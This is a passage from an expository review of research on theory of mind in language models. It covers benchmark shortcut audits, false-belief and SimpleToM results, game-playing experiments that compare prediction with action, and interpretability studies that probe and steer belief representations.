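Every method raised accuracy on the familiar test above 93 percent but lowered it on the new test. A developer who looked only at ExploreToM would have thought the training had almost solved the problem. The larger model had no real advantage there, perhaps because learning a few simple rules doesn't take much capacity.

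Hi-ToM is an imperfect choice for the new test, since it is one of the four flagged benchmarks. The models may have lost some ability to reason about beliefs, or they may have applied ExploreToM's rules to stories where a different rule works. In either case, what they learned on ExploreToM didn't transfer to Hi-ToM. Their written reasoning on ExploreToM also got worse. Zhong and colleagues had other language models rate its logical consistency out of 10, and the score fell from 4.5 before training to 1.0 after.

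### What models learn from cleaner tests

The researchers then trained models on the four benchmarks in which they had found no serious shortcuts. On OpenToM, a set of stories, supervised fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 46 percent to 83 percent, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised it to 89 percent. Reinforcement learning without reasoning reached only 79 percent, so the reward alone doesn't explain the improvement to 89 percent. But the supervised models weren't trained on examples of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether such examples would have helped them do as well.

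On two benchmarks that combine video and text, reinforcement learning with reasoning raised average accuracy from 44 to 82 percent, while supervised fine-tuning reached 75 percent.

Models trained with reasoning also did better than supervised models when the tests were changed. In one test, the researchers changed a word or two in a story to reverse the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 83 to 66 percent, while the reasoning model's fell from 89 to 81. In another test, they trained models only on questions about what one character thinks, then asked what one character thinks another thinks. The supervised model got 65 percent of these right and the reasoning model 74 percent, compared with 46 percent before training.

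The results were much weaker when the researchers trained a model on OpenToM and tested it on ToMATO, a benchmark made of conversations. Supervised training lowered accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5 to 56.8 percent. Training with reasoning, which had added 43 points on OpenToM, added only about 3 on ToMATO, bringing accuracy to 70.4 percent. A model trained on ToMATO itself reached 90 percent. Some of what the model learned from OpenToM was general, but most of it seems to have been specific to that benchmark's stories and questions.

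Even the general part is a skill at answering questions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a model would act on its answers. Other researchers have studied this with the SimpleToM benchmark.

### Beliefs and intentions

Zhong and colleagues found that questions about intentions were much harder to answer with shortcuts than questions about beliefs. They attribute the difference to how much reasoning each kind of question requires. In most of these stories, a character's belief about where something is depends only on which events she saw, so a program could log what each character saw and look up the answer. Such a log separates what a character has seen from what is actually the case, much like the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill describe, so it is not necessarily a shortcut. But the stories in the flagged benchmarks are so regular that a model often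 doesn't need even the log.

Intentions are harder to infer from events, because the same action can serve different aims. Zhong and colleagues note that someone opening a fridge at home is probably hungry, while someone opening one in a hospital may be looking for medicine. Their training results fit this explanation. Written reasoning helped most with questions about attitudes. On these OpenToM questions, the 7B model scored 76 percent with it, compared with 65 percent after supervised training and 36 percent after reinforcement without reasoning.

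This finding matters for intent following, which depends on working out aims as well as beliefs. But the audit could only find rules that a language model generated and that fit in a short program, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain. A model could answer many questions about intentions by learning what people usually want in each setting, which no short rule would capture. Such a model would fail with a principal who wants something unusual, as would the rule against deleting the last complete backup.

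Question type isn't the only thing that matters, either. OpenToM also asks where characters think things are, and it passed the audit.

### What word statistics can explain

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, so some researchers suspect that the models pass false-belief tasks by using patterns in how words occur together. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 41 models with public parameters to test how far such patterns can account for success on these tasks.

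In one of their stories, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David is out when she moves it in some versions and present in others. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with a sentence about where he looks for it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, varying which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned last, so that a model couldn't succeed just by naming the most recent one.

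Only 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models were right 56.4 percent of the time on average, and the best were right 74.5 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. In an earlier study with the same stories, 613 people were right 82.7 percent of the time. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

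Trott and colleagues also found that none of the models' probabilities could fully account for people's answers. Knowing whether David had seen the move still helped predict what people would say after taking each model's probabilities into account. This suggests that people use something beyond the patterns these models had learned, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

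Word patterns did explain a smaller effect. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story ended with "David thinks" than when it described where he looked, probably because people often say "he thinks" when they suspect he is wrong. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Requests to an assistant often lack this cue, so an assistant can't always rely on it. The woman who wants her old backup deleted, for example, doesn't say "I think the new one is complete".

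These results leave open whether a model trained on text can represent beliefs. Predicting a story well may require keeping track of what its characters know, so training on word statistics could itself produce a model of mental states. The study measured how much these 41 models learned, and others might learn more. It also tested only next-word predictions, without letting the models reason first.

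### Models that reason before answering

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's R1. Ullman's stories had been public for years and might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones based on the same changes. On 14 questions, Claude scored 10 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and R1 and the smaller Grok-3-mini scored 9 each.

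In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues gave partial credit for such corrections. They conclude that reasoning made the models more reliable at using an ability they already had, rather than giving them a new one. The example fits that conclusion, but they couldn't test it directly because turning off Claude's reasoning doesn't restore the model as it was before it learned to reason.

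All the models did badly on two of the changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, but every model answered that he would look for it on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and never considered what Adu could see when he came in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the scene.

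The question may also be unclear. In Ullman's version of this story, the character looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues' version leaves this out. A person might reasonably answer "the chest", meaning the place Adu has in mind as he walks in. The researchers didn't give their stories to people, and Strachan and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that everyone would give the intended answer.

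None of these studies tested a model newer than the GPT-5 generation of 2025, so they don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail on altered stories. The error rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't be used to estimate that.

De Haan and colleagues also report results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) obtained with a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, got 96 to 100 percent of the false-belief questions right, depending on the version and how much it reasoned. But when a character's belief was true, it got only 36 to 49 percent right. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, getting 38.5 percent right on false beliefs and 80.5 percent on true ones. A model that always answered as if the character had missed the latest change would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, and o1's scores tended strongly toward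 this pattern.

An assistant with the same tendency would do well in the original backup case but would probably still treat the request as a mistake when the woman had read the notice. An average over both kinds of case could hide this error, so developers need a separate score for each.

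## Experiments that compare predicting others with acting well

Tests that ask questions about stories can't show whether an assistant would act on the information it has about someone's beliefs. Several teams have therefore compared how well models predict others with how well the models themselves choose actions.

### Two formulas and a simple game

Riemer and colleagues turn literal and functional theory of mind into two formulas. Suppose a partner takes the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>T</sub>* over *T* rounds, and a model predicts *â*<sub>1</sub> to *â<sub>T</sub>*. The literal loss is

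*L*<sub>literal</sub> = *D*( *φ*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>T</sub>*), *φ*(*â*<sub>1</sub>, …, *â<sub>T</sub>*) ).

Here *φ* translates actions into whatever the tester cares about, such as the partner's beliefs or intentions, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, *φ* leaves the actions as they are and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions. The functional regret is

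*Δ*<sub>functional</sub> = Σ<sub>*t* = 1…*T*</sub> ( *r<sub>t</sub>*<sup>best</sup> − *r<sub>t</sub>* ),

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the model's reward in round *t* and *r<sub>t</sub>*<sup>best</sup> is what the best possible response to this particular partner would have earned. The first formula ignores the model's own actions and the second ignores its predictions, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

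For example, a player might face a partner who plays Rock in all 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Always playing Paper earns 1 point per round. Playing the three moves equally often averages 0 because the wins and losses cancel, so its regret is 1 point per round.

Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, predicted partners of this kind correctly 96.8 percent of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 points per round. Its regret would have been much lower if it had acted on its predictions. If the partner played Rock and the model wrongly predicted Scissors, it would play Rock and tie, which is 1 point worse than winning. If it wrongly predicted Paper, it would play Scissors and lose, which is 2 points worse. At an average of 1.5 points per error, errors in 3.2 percent of rounds would produce a regret of about 0.05 points per round, roughly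 a twentieth of the actual figure.

In the long run, no opponent can beat a player who plays the three moves equally often. Game theorists call this the equilibrium strategy, and some would defend a model that plays it. Riemer and colleagues reply that it guards against the worst possible opponent but wastes the chance to respond to the actual one. Few people would want an assistant that planned for the worst possible user instead of responding to them.

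The high prediction score is less impressive than it sounds, though. The researchers gave the model a written record of the earlier rounds and compared the probabilities it assigned to each move as the next word. After forty lines that end in "Rock", a system trained to continue text can easily predict another "Rock". The accuracy of another model, Mixtral, fell from 96.7 to 59.6 percent when the researchers instead asked it to state its prediction as an answer to a question.

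### Results from three games

Riemer and colleagues also used two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players score only if they choose the same option. Each player gets 10 points if it is the option they prefer and 7 if it is the one the other player prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 8 points if they both cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

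The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and the points lost per round against partners who never changed their move. The prompts and the names of the moves varied somewhat between rows, so small differences between models mean little.

| Player (year of release) | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1%, loses 0.86 | 94.4%, loses 2.32 | 93.5%, loses 2.89 |
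| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7%, loses 0.54 | 97.3%, loses 2.06 | 97.8%, loses 0.95 |
| Llama-3 70B (2024) | 72.4%, loses 0.44 | 84.6%, loses 1.39 | 82.3%, loses 1.00 |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 91.1%, loses 0.18 | 93.5%, loses 1.96 | 90.4%, loses 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B (2025) | 63.7%, loses 0.07 | 97.2%, loses 0.13 | 83.1%, loses 0.12 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4%, loses 0.08 | 98.7%, loses 0.21 | 98.6%, loses 0.09 |

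The counting program keeps a table of what happened after each pair of moves and learns by trial which move works best. It wasn't given the payoffs, but it still played better than every language model except the last.

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of adaptation here. Against a partner who never changes, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so a player can play perfectly without predicting anything. Always cooperating would lose 3.5 points per round on average, and playing randomly would lose 1.75. Llama-2's loss of 2.89 suggests that it mostly cooperated, which some people would consider decent behavior.

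That explanation doesn't apply to the Battle of the Sexes, where failing to match the partner leaves both players worse off. Mixtral predicted its partner's choice 97 percent of the time but still lost about 2 points per round, roughly half the loss expected from random play.

### When the model already knows the partner's next move

To test whether better predictions would help, the researchers told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, so it only had to find the right response in the rules. Because they had given the moves neutral names such as J and F, the model couldn't rely on having read that paper beats rock.

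The model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 0.44 to 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 1.00 to 0.84, and in the Battle of the Sexes it hardly changed, from 1.39 to 1.34. Reminding the model to maximize its points helped further, but the counting program, which had to learn everything from experience, still did better in all three games. Without the record of earlier rounds, the model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play, even though the prompt still contained the rules and the partner's next move.

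The model had been told its partner's next move, so this part of the gap must come from failing to choose a good response, not from failing to predict the partner. The failure also depended on the prompt. When Llama-3 was shown three worked examples and allowed to reason first, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was only 0.12, even though it wasn't told the next move. The same prompting raised its regret in the prisoner's dilemma to 2.77.

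The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 played a version of the Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns getting their preferred option, but it didn't take turns when it played.

### Acting well while predicting badly

The distilled DeepSeek model has the opposite problem. DeepSeek made it by training a smaller model on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. In Rock, Paper, Scissors it lost 0.07 points per round, slightly less than the counting program, but correctly predicted only 63.7 percent of its partners' moves. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.54 points per round. Its good play must have come from something other than the predictions it gave.

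Riemer and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason may reduce its ability to predict. The way they asked for predictions may also have affected the results. When Mixtral reasoned first, its predictions in this game were right only 33.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Such a low score may reflect how a model reasons about the question more than what information it has.

The researchers then gave the distilled model partners that responded to its moves. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the new partner always played the move that would have beaten the model's last one. If the model played Paper, for example, the partner played Scissors next, so the model should have followed with Rock. A player who notices this pattern can win every round. The distilled model lost 0.91 points per round, close to random play, while the counting program lost 0.22.

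It did very well in the Battle of the Sexes against a partner who copied its last move, losing only 0.05 points per round. But a player can manage that by choosing its own favorite option every time. (The loss printed for the prisoner's dilemma, 4.79 points per round, is more than the roughly 3 points that the payoffs allow, so it is safer to ignore it.)

Repeating whatever worked last time would produce much of this pattern. That simple rule is nearly perfect against a partner who never changes or one who copies you, but it fails against one who plays to beat your last move. The results don't prove that the model used this rule, but they do show that testing the model only with unchanging partners would have badly misled a developer.

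*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports another case of success without the expected reasoning. A persuader had to get a target to choose the persuader's favorite of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. The target would pick that proposal only after learning two particular facts, and would pick a different one after learning everything. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to find out.

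OpenAI's o3 excelled at persuading a program that responded only to relevant information when o3 could see the program's knowledge and values. When it couldn't see them, it did no better than chance, although the program would have answered truthfully if asked about them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were people, however, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the targets' knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without explicit reasoning about minds, for instance through rhetoric.

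An assistant that doesn't know whether the woman has read the failure notice is in the same position as o3 in the harder condition. It could ask her, but it would first have to realize that the answer matters.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found a related gap with stories in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* They rewrote Sally-Anne stories so that a model had to choose whom to help. In one, Owen is out when Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to use the suit soon. Owen is the one to help, because he doesn't know where it is. GPT-4 got 93 percent of the original questions about beliefs right but chose the right person only 50 percent of the time (guessing would give 26 percent). Models did much better when the story included a hint such as "Owen will look for the suit in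 the cupboard", so they could use the belief once it was pointed out.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *SimpleToM*, from 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time. The team later tested newer models, including GPT-5.

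| Percent correct | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Scores far below 50 percent can't come from guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she had known about the mold, even after saying that she didn't. The word "reasonable" may be part of the problem, since a model could think the question is whether buying moldy chips is a good idea, but the same kind of error appears in the predictions. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbor would keep away from the snake, although the neighbor had no way of knowing about it.

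Gu and colleagues found that reminding a model in the prompt of its own answer about what the character knew helped more than general advice to reason. With the reminder, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting behavior rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent, and Claude's from 67.0 to 96.9, although the reminder added no new facts. Accuracy on judgments improved less evenly, reaching 84.1 percent for Claude but only 42.2 for GPT-4o.

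Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied how much of this gap researchers can close. On SimpleToM, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recognized what characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Its overall score of 51.5 percent hid both facts. (Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1 and 38.5 percent for the same model, perhaps because they scored its answers differently.)

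Saxena and colleagues ask whether the model can't infer behavior from a belief, or can but doesn't. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behavior questions from 28.9 to 63.2 percent, which suggests that many of its errors came from not using an ability it had. Adding a few steps of training on a related question just before each test question raised accuracy to 69.7 percent. With that training but no reminder, accuracy reached only 37.1 percent, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

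The rest of the evidence is less encouraging. Showing Llama an answered question from the same family of stories raised its accuracy on behavior to 66.0 percent but lowered its accuracy on judgments from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time, the researchers gave models a table of what the characters thought and felt. This raised Llama's accuracy only from 19.7 percent under ordinary testing to 22.0 percent. Like the Llama model that already knew its partner's next move, it gained little from the information. The three models in the study were fairly small, at 7 to 20 billion parameters, but GPT-5's scores in the table above suggest that larger models can have a similar, though smaller, gap.

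Both teams call predicting and judging behavior *applied* theory of mind, which can easily mislead, because a model that says Mary will pay for the chips is still predicting someone else. Under Riemer and colleagues' definitions, this is literal theory of mind, and the gap in SimpleToM is between two kinds of prediction. The equivalent questions in the backup case are whether the woman knows that the new backup failed, whether she will say yes if the assistant asks "Delete the old backup?", and whether her request was reasonable. An assistant could answer all three correctly and still delete the files.

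The second question still matters in practice. If an assistant knows she is mistaken but expects her to act as if she weren't, it would assume that asking her to confirm is enough to protect her.

### Cooperating in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests action more directly. It places teams of two or more agents in a simulated 3D house and gives them jobs such as moving a picture frame to the right cabinet. Each agent can enter only some rooms, can send only a few messages, and has private information that others may need. A team succeeds if the objects end up in the right places. Afterward, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows, for example whether that agent thinks the fridge is open, so they can compare acting and reporting on the same tasks.

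A coding agent wrote the 300 tasks. Planning software confirmed that each task had a solution, and two language models rated its quality. The team also ran each task with all the private information made public and rejected it if the agents still failed, since the difficulty would then lie in handling objects or finding rooms. Without this check, 51 percent of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. The team examined 50 tasks by hand and found that 49 required the stated depth of reasoning about who knows what.

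The table shows success rates averaged over three attempts at each task. It covers 40 tasks in each of two sets, which Juneja and colleagues call standard and hard.

| Percent successful | Standard, acting | Standard, reporting | Hard, acting | Hard, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
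| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

No model solved any hard task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro solved eight of the 40 hard tasks, each in only one attempt. Some attempts by Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 were missing, and the researchers counted these as failures.

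Juneja and colleagues emphasize that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use that information. This describes the results on the hard tasks well, but not all the results on the standard ones, where both Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. Gemini-Flash completed 22.5 percent of the standard tasks in all three attempts, but answered the belief questions correctly in all three only 12.5 percent of the time.

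The size of the gap on the hard tasks is difficult to interpret. A task can require many good decisions, and one mistake may ruin it. If a team needed five good decisions and got each one right 80 percent of the time, it would succeed in 33 percent of attempts, and it would succeed in all three attempts less than 4 percent of the time. The reporting scores also rose on the hard tasks, from 27.5 to 63.3 percent for Gemini-Pro, so the belief questions there were probably easier.

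The way the researchers produced the tasks also favors a gap. They gave the coding agent example tasks to build on, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80 percent of the examples for the standard set and 90 percent of those for the hard set. According to an appendix, a task normally entered the benchmark only after a model with partial information had failed it. The researchers didn't select for wrong answers to belief questions in the same way. Filtering on one score but not the other would create a gap even if models were equally good at both. The hard set is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often models fail at ordinary cooperation.

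The individual failures are more informative. In one, an agent knew that the picture frame belonged in cabinet 43, in a kitchen it couldn't enter, but spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. A second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third to put the frame there. By the time the first agent shared the location, it was too late to move the frame. The researchers attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to similar breakdowns, such as withholding a fact that a partner needed or sending it to the wrong partner.

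*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on failures in teams of language models, cautions that some coordination failures may come from communication rules, tool use or system design and have nothing to do with a partner's beliefs. The check with public information rules out many such causes in EnactToM, but a failure to share information still doesn't prove that an agent lacks a model of its partner. An agent following the rule "send your most specific fact first, to anyone you can reach" would have saved the picture frame without considering what anyone knew. When Juneja and colleagues allowed the private instructions to specify whom to ask and what to pass on, the average success rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 percent.

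### What the gap means for the two views

These experiments support the behavioral view's advice that developers must watch an assistant act to know how it will act. Some real incidents show a similar gap between what a system says and what it does. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when an assistant only informs a person who makes the decision. Once the assistant can delete files itself, its score on questions about beliefs is weak evidence that it will protect the files.

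Systems that predict well but act badly don't refute the view that following intent requires a model of the speaker's mind, since their correct answers never established that they had such a model. But Llama-3 played badly even when it had exact information about what its partner would do, so a better model of the partner would not have been enough. An assistant also needs to work out which action serves the person and take it.

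A developer also can't tell what to repair from behavior alone. Suppose an assistant deletes the old backup when it should warn the woman. The developer could ask it whether she knows that the new backup failed. If it says no, the developer could repeat the request with that answer in the prompt, as Gu and colleagues did. An assistant that now warns her had the information but wasn't using it. If it still deletes the backup, the developer could state that she doesn't know about the failure and wants to keep one good copy. If it deletes the backup even then, the problem is in how it makes decisions, and more training on false-belief stories is unlikely to help.

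The systems that acted well while predicting badly are harder to fit into either view. The distilled DeepSeek model seems to confirm that a system can serve a partner well without predicting them, and its collapse against a partner who responded to it seems to confirm that such success is fragile. Yet the counting program, which had nothing resembling a model of a mind, did much better with the same partner. It only needed to record what the partner did after each of the program's moves. The partners in these games followed fixed rules and had no beliefs or wishes to track, unlike a woman who asks for a deletion, whose table of past requests may contain no case in which she was mistaken.

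## Tests for an underlying model of other minds

Unlike a table of past requests, a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions might help with a mistake that nobody has made before. Some researchers have looked for such a model by checking whether a language model's answers are consistent with a single theory of minds, and others have looked inside the network.

### Predictions and explanations that should agree

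If an assistant used a single causal model to both predict and explain the woman's requests, its predictions and explanations would have to agree, even if the model was wrong about people. An assistant could therefore pass a test for this agreement while using a theory of minds quite unlike ours.

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a test of this kind in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. In its first setting, *ContainerWorld*, a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. There are 243 combinations of his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would choose and recorded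 the probability it gave to each answer.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a program that weighs beliefs, desires and distance as people do than with programs that left something out. The man should take the box in 85 percent of cases, because he has reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes, but GPT-4o did not simply answer "box" every time.

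GPT-4o's predictions also determine what it should infer from the man's choice. If *B* stands for his beliefs, *D* for his desires and *A* for his action, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*D* | *B*, *A*) ∝ *P*(*A* | *B*, *D*) × *P*(*D*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose he believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges. GPT-4o might put the chance that he walks to the basket at 10 percent if he likes both fruits, 5 percent if he likes only apples, and 60 percent if he likes only oranges. If these tastes were equally likely to begin with and he does walk to the basket, the probability that he likes only oranges is 60/(10 + 5 + 60), or 80 percent. When the researchers separately ask GPT-4o what he likes, it should give about the same probability.

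They also used a looser check that ignores the probabilities. They told GPT-4o that the man has the inferred belief or desire, and the inference passed if GPT-4o predicted the action it was supposed to explain.

The researchers then repeated everything in *MovieWorld*, where a man at a foreign film festival doesn't speak the language well enough to ask what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action movie, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and every case in one world has a counterpart in the other.

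| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation with Bayes' rule, MovieWorld | Passed the looser check, MovieWorld | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.57 | 83.5% | 0.18 |
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 81.1% | 0.78 |
| Both at once | 0.13 | 88.9% | 0.39 |

In ContainerWorld, none of GPT-4o's inferences correlated positively with what its own predictions implied. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but its results on the looser check suggest that this conclusion is too strong. The researchers asked about each situation once for each possible action, so a system that gave the same explanation whatever the man did would pass that check exactly half the time. GPT-4o did much better. Even a perfectly coherent system couldn't always reach 100 percent. For example, if a man likes both kinds of film, no belief about what is showing explains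 why he would wait for the later one. The program that reasons as people do could therefore pass at most 83 percent of the questions about beliefs.

On the other hand, almost any belief explains why someone took the nearer option. A system that confidently picks one explanation can pass the looser check even if its probabilities are far from what Bayes' rule requires. That isn't enough for an assistant, which has to judge which explanation is more likely. For example, the woman may want the old backup gone because she thinks she has a new one, or because she has promised to erase a customer's records.

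The comparison between worlds tests how general GPT-4o's method is. Its predictions about actions in the two worlds correlated at 0.48, although the researchers expected nearly perfect agreement. Some difference is reasonable, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a greater burden than walking fifty steps. But that difference in burden does not easily explain why inferences about beliefs were fairly consistent across the worlds while those about desires were almost unrelated.

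All these results come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do similarly, because these models have trouble recovering causal structure from statistics. They haven't tested any others, though, so the results don't establish how coherent the models of late 2026 are. The Bayesian test requires access to the probabilities behind a model's answers, which ruled out Claude 3.5. The looser check needs only the answers, so a developer could run it on any model.

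### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises layer by layer. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers train to detect specific information in the activations. They might run a thousand stories through the model, label each by whether the main character knows what happened, and look for a weighted sum of activations that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on new stories, the activations contain that information.

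But the network may not use the information that can be read from its activations. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from its sound, although the sound doesn't move the car. Researchers test what the network uses with causal interventions. They can *steer* it by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, or *patch* it by copying activations from its run on one story into its run on another. These experiments test whether the system itself uses a model, whereas the theorems about robust agents concern models that an observer could calculate from a policy.

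Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, studied Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Many attention heads carried information about what was in the pitcher. Most heads carried none about what Noor believed, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers identified her belief more than 80 percent of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probing results for a model that processes video.

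Steering Mistral toward "Noor believes this" barely affected its answers, so a direction that a probe can read may not change behavior. A direction that combined "Noor believes this" with "this is false" worked better. The table shows the effect on questions about beliefs for Mistral and another small model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Percent correct | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions of the story |
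|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mainly said more often that the character was mistaken, which raised its accuracy on one version and lowered it on the other. The number of stories DeepSeek got right in both versions hardly changed.

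Zhu and colleagues then used the direction they had found for questions about beliefs to steer Mistral on other questions. When the character had missed the change, steering raised accuracy from 30 to 40 percent in predicting her action, and from 22 to 38 percent in inferring her belief from her action. The direction therefore isn't tied to one form of question, although steering also lowered accuracy in inferring her belief from 91 to 73 percent when she had seen the change.

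### How a network looks up what someone believes

Steering shows that a representation affects the answer, but not how the network gets from the story to that answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced some of those steps in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave a model stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, then asked it what one of the characters believes a container holds.

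They found that the network labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the labels for Carla and her container with the label for her drink. When a question mentions Carla and the container, the network uses their labels to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these two retrievals a *lookback*. A lookback works like a coat check, where one half of a ticket stays with the coat and the owner brings back the other half.

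The best evidence comes from a patching experiment on Llama-3-70B, which copied activations at the end of the prompt from one story into another. The correct answer was "tea" for the first story and "coffee" for the second, which had different drinks and the characters in the opposite order. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the second story's answer to "tea", because the network had already retrieved that word. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which wasn't correct for either story. This makes sense if those layers hold the label "first drink", which the network then looks up in the second story, where the first drink is beer.

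When a story states that one character can see what the other does, the network creates another label and uses it to add to what the observer knows. Patching this information into a story where the character couldn't see changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The researchers are less certain exactly what the network retrieves in this step.

This is stronger evidence of an organized method than any test score, because the researchers predicted the odd answer "beer" from their account of how the network works. But the stories stated outright who could see whom, and the researchers examined only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. The network's representations also resemble the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill describe, which link a person to an object and its properties, and they don't include what Carla wants.

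### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

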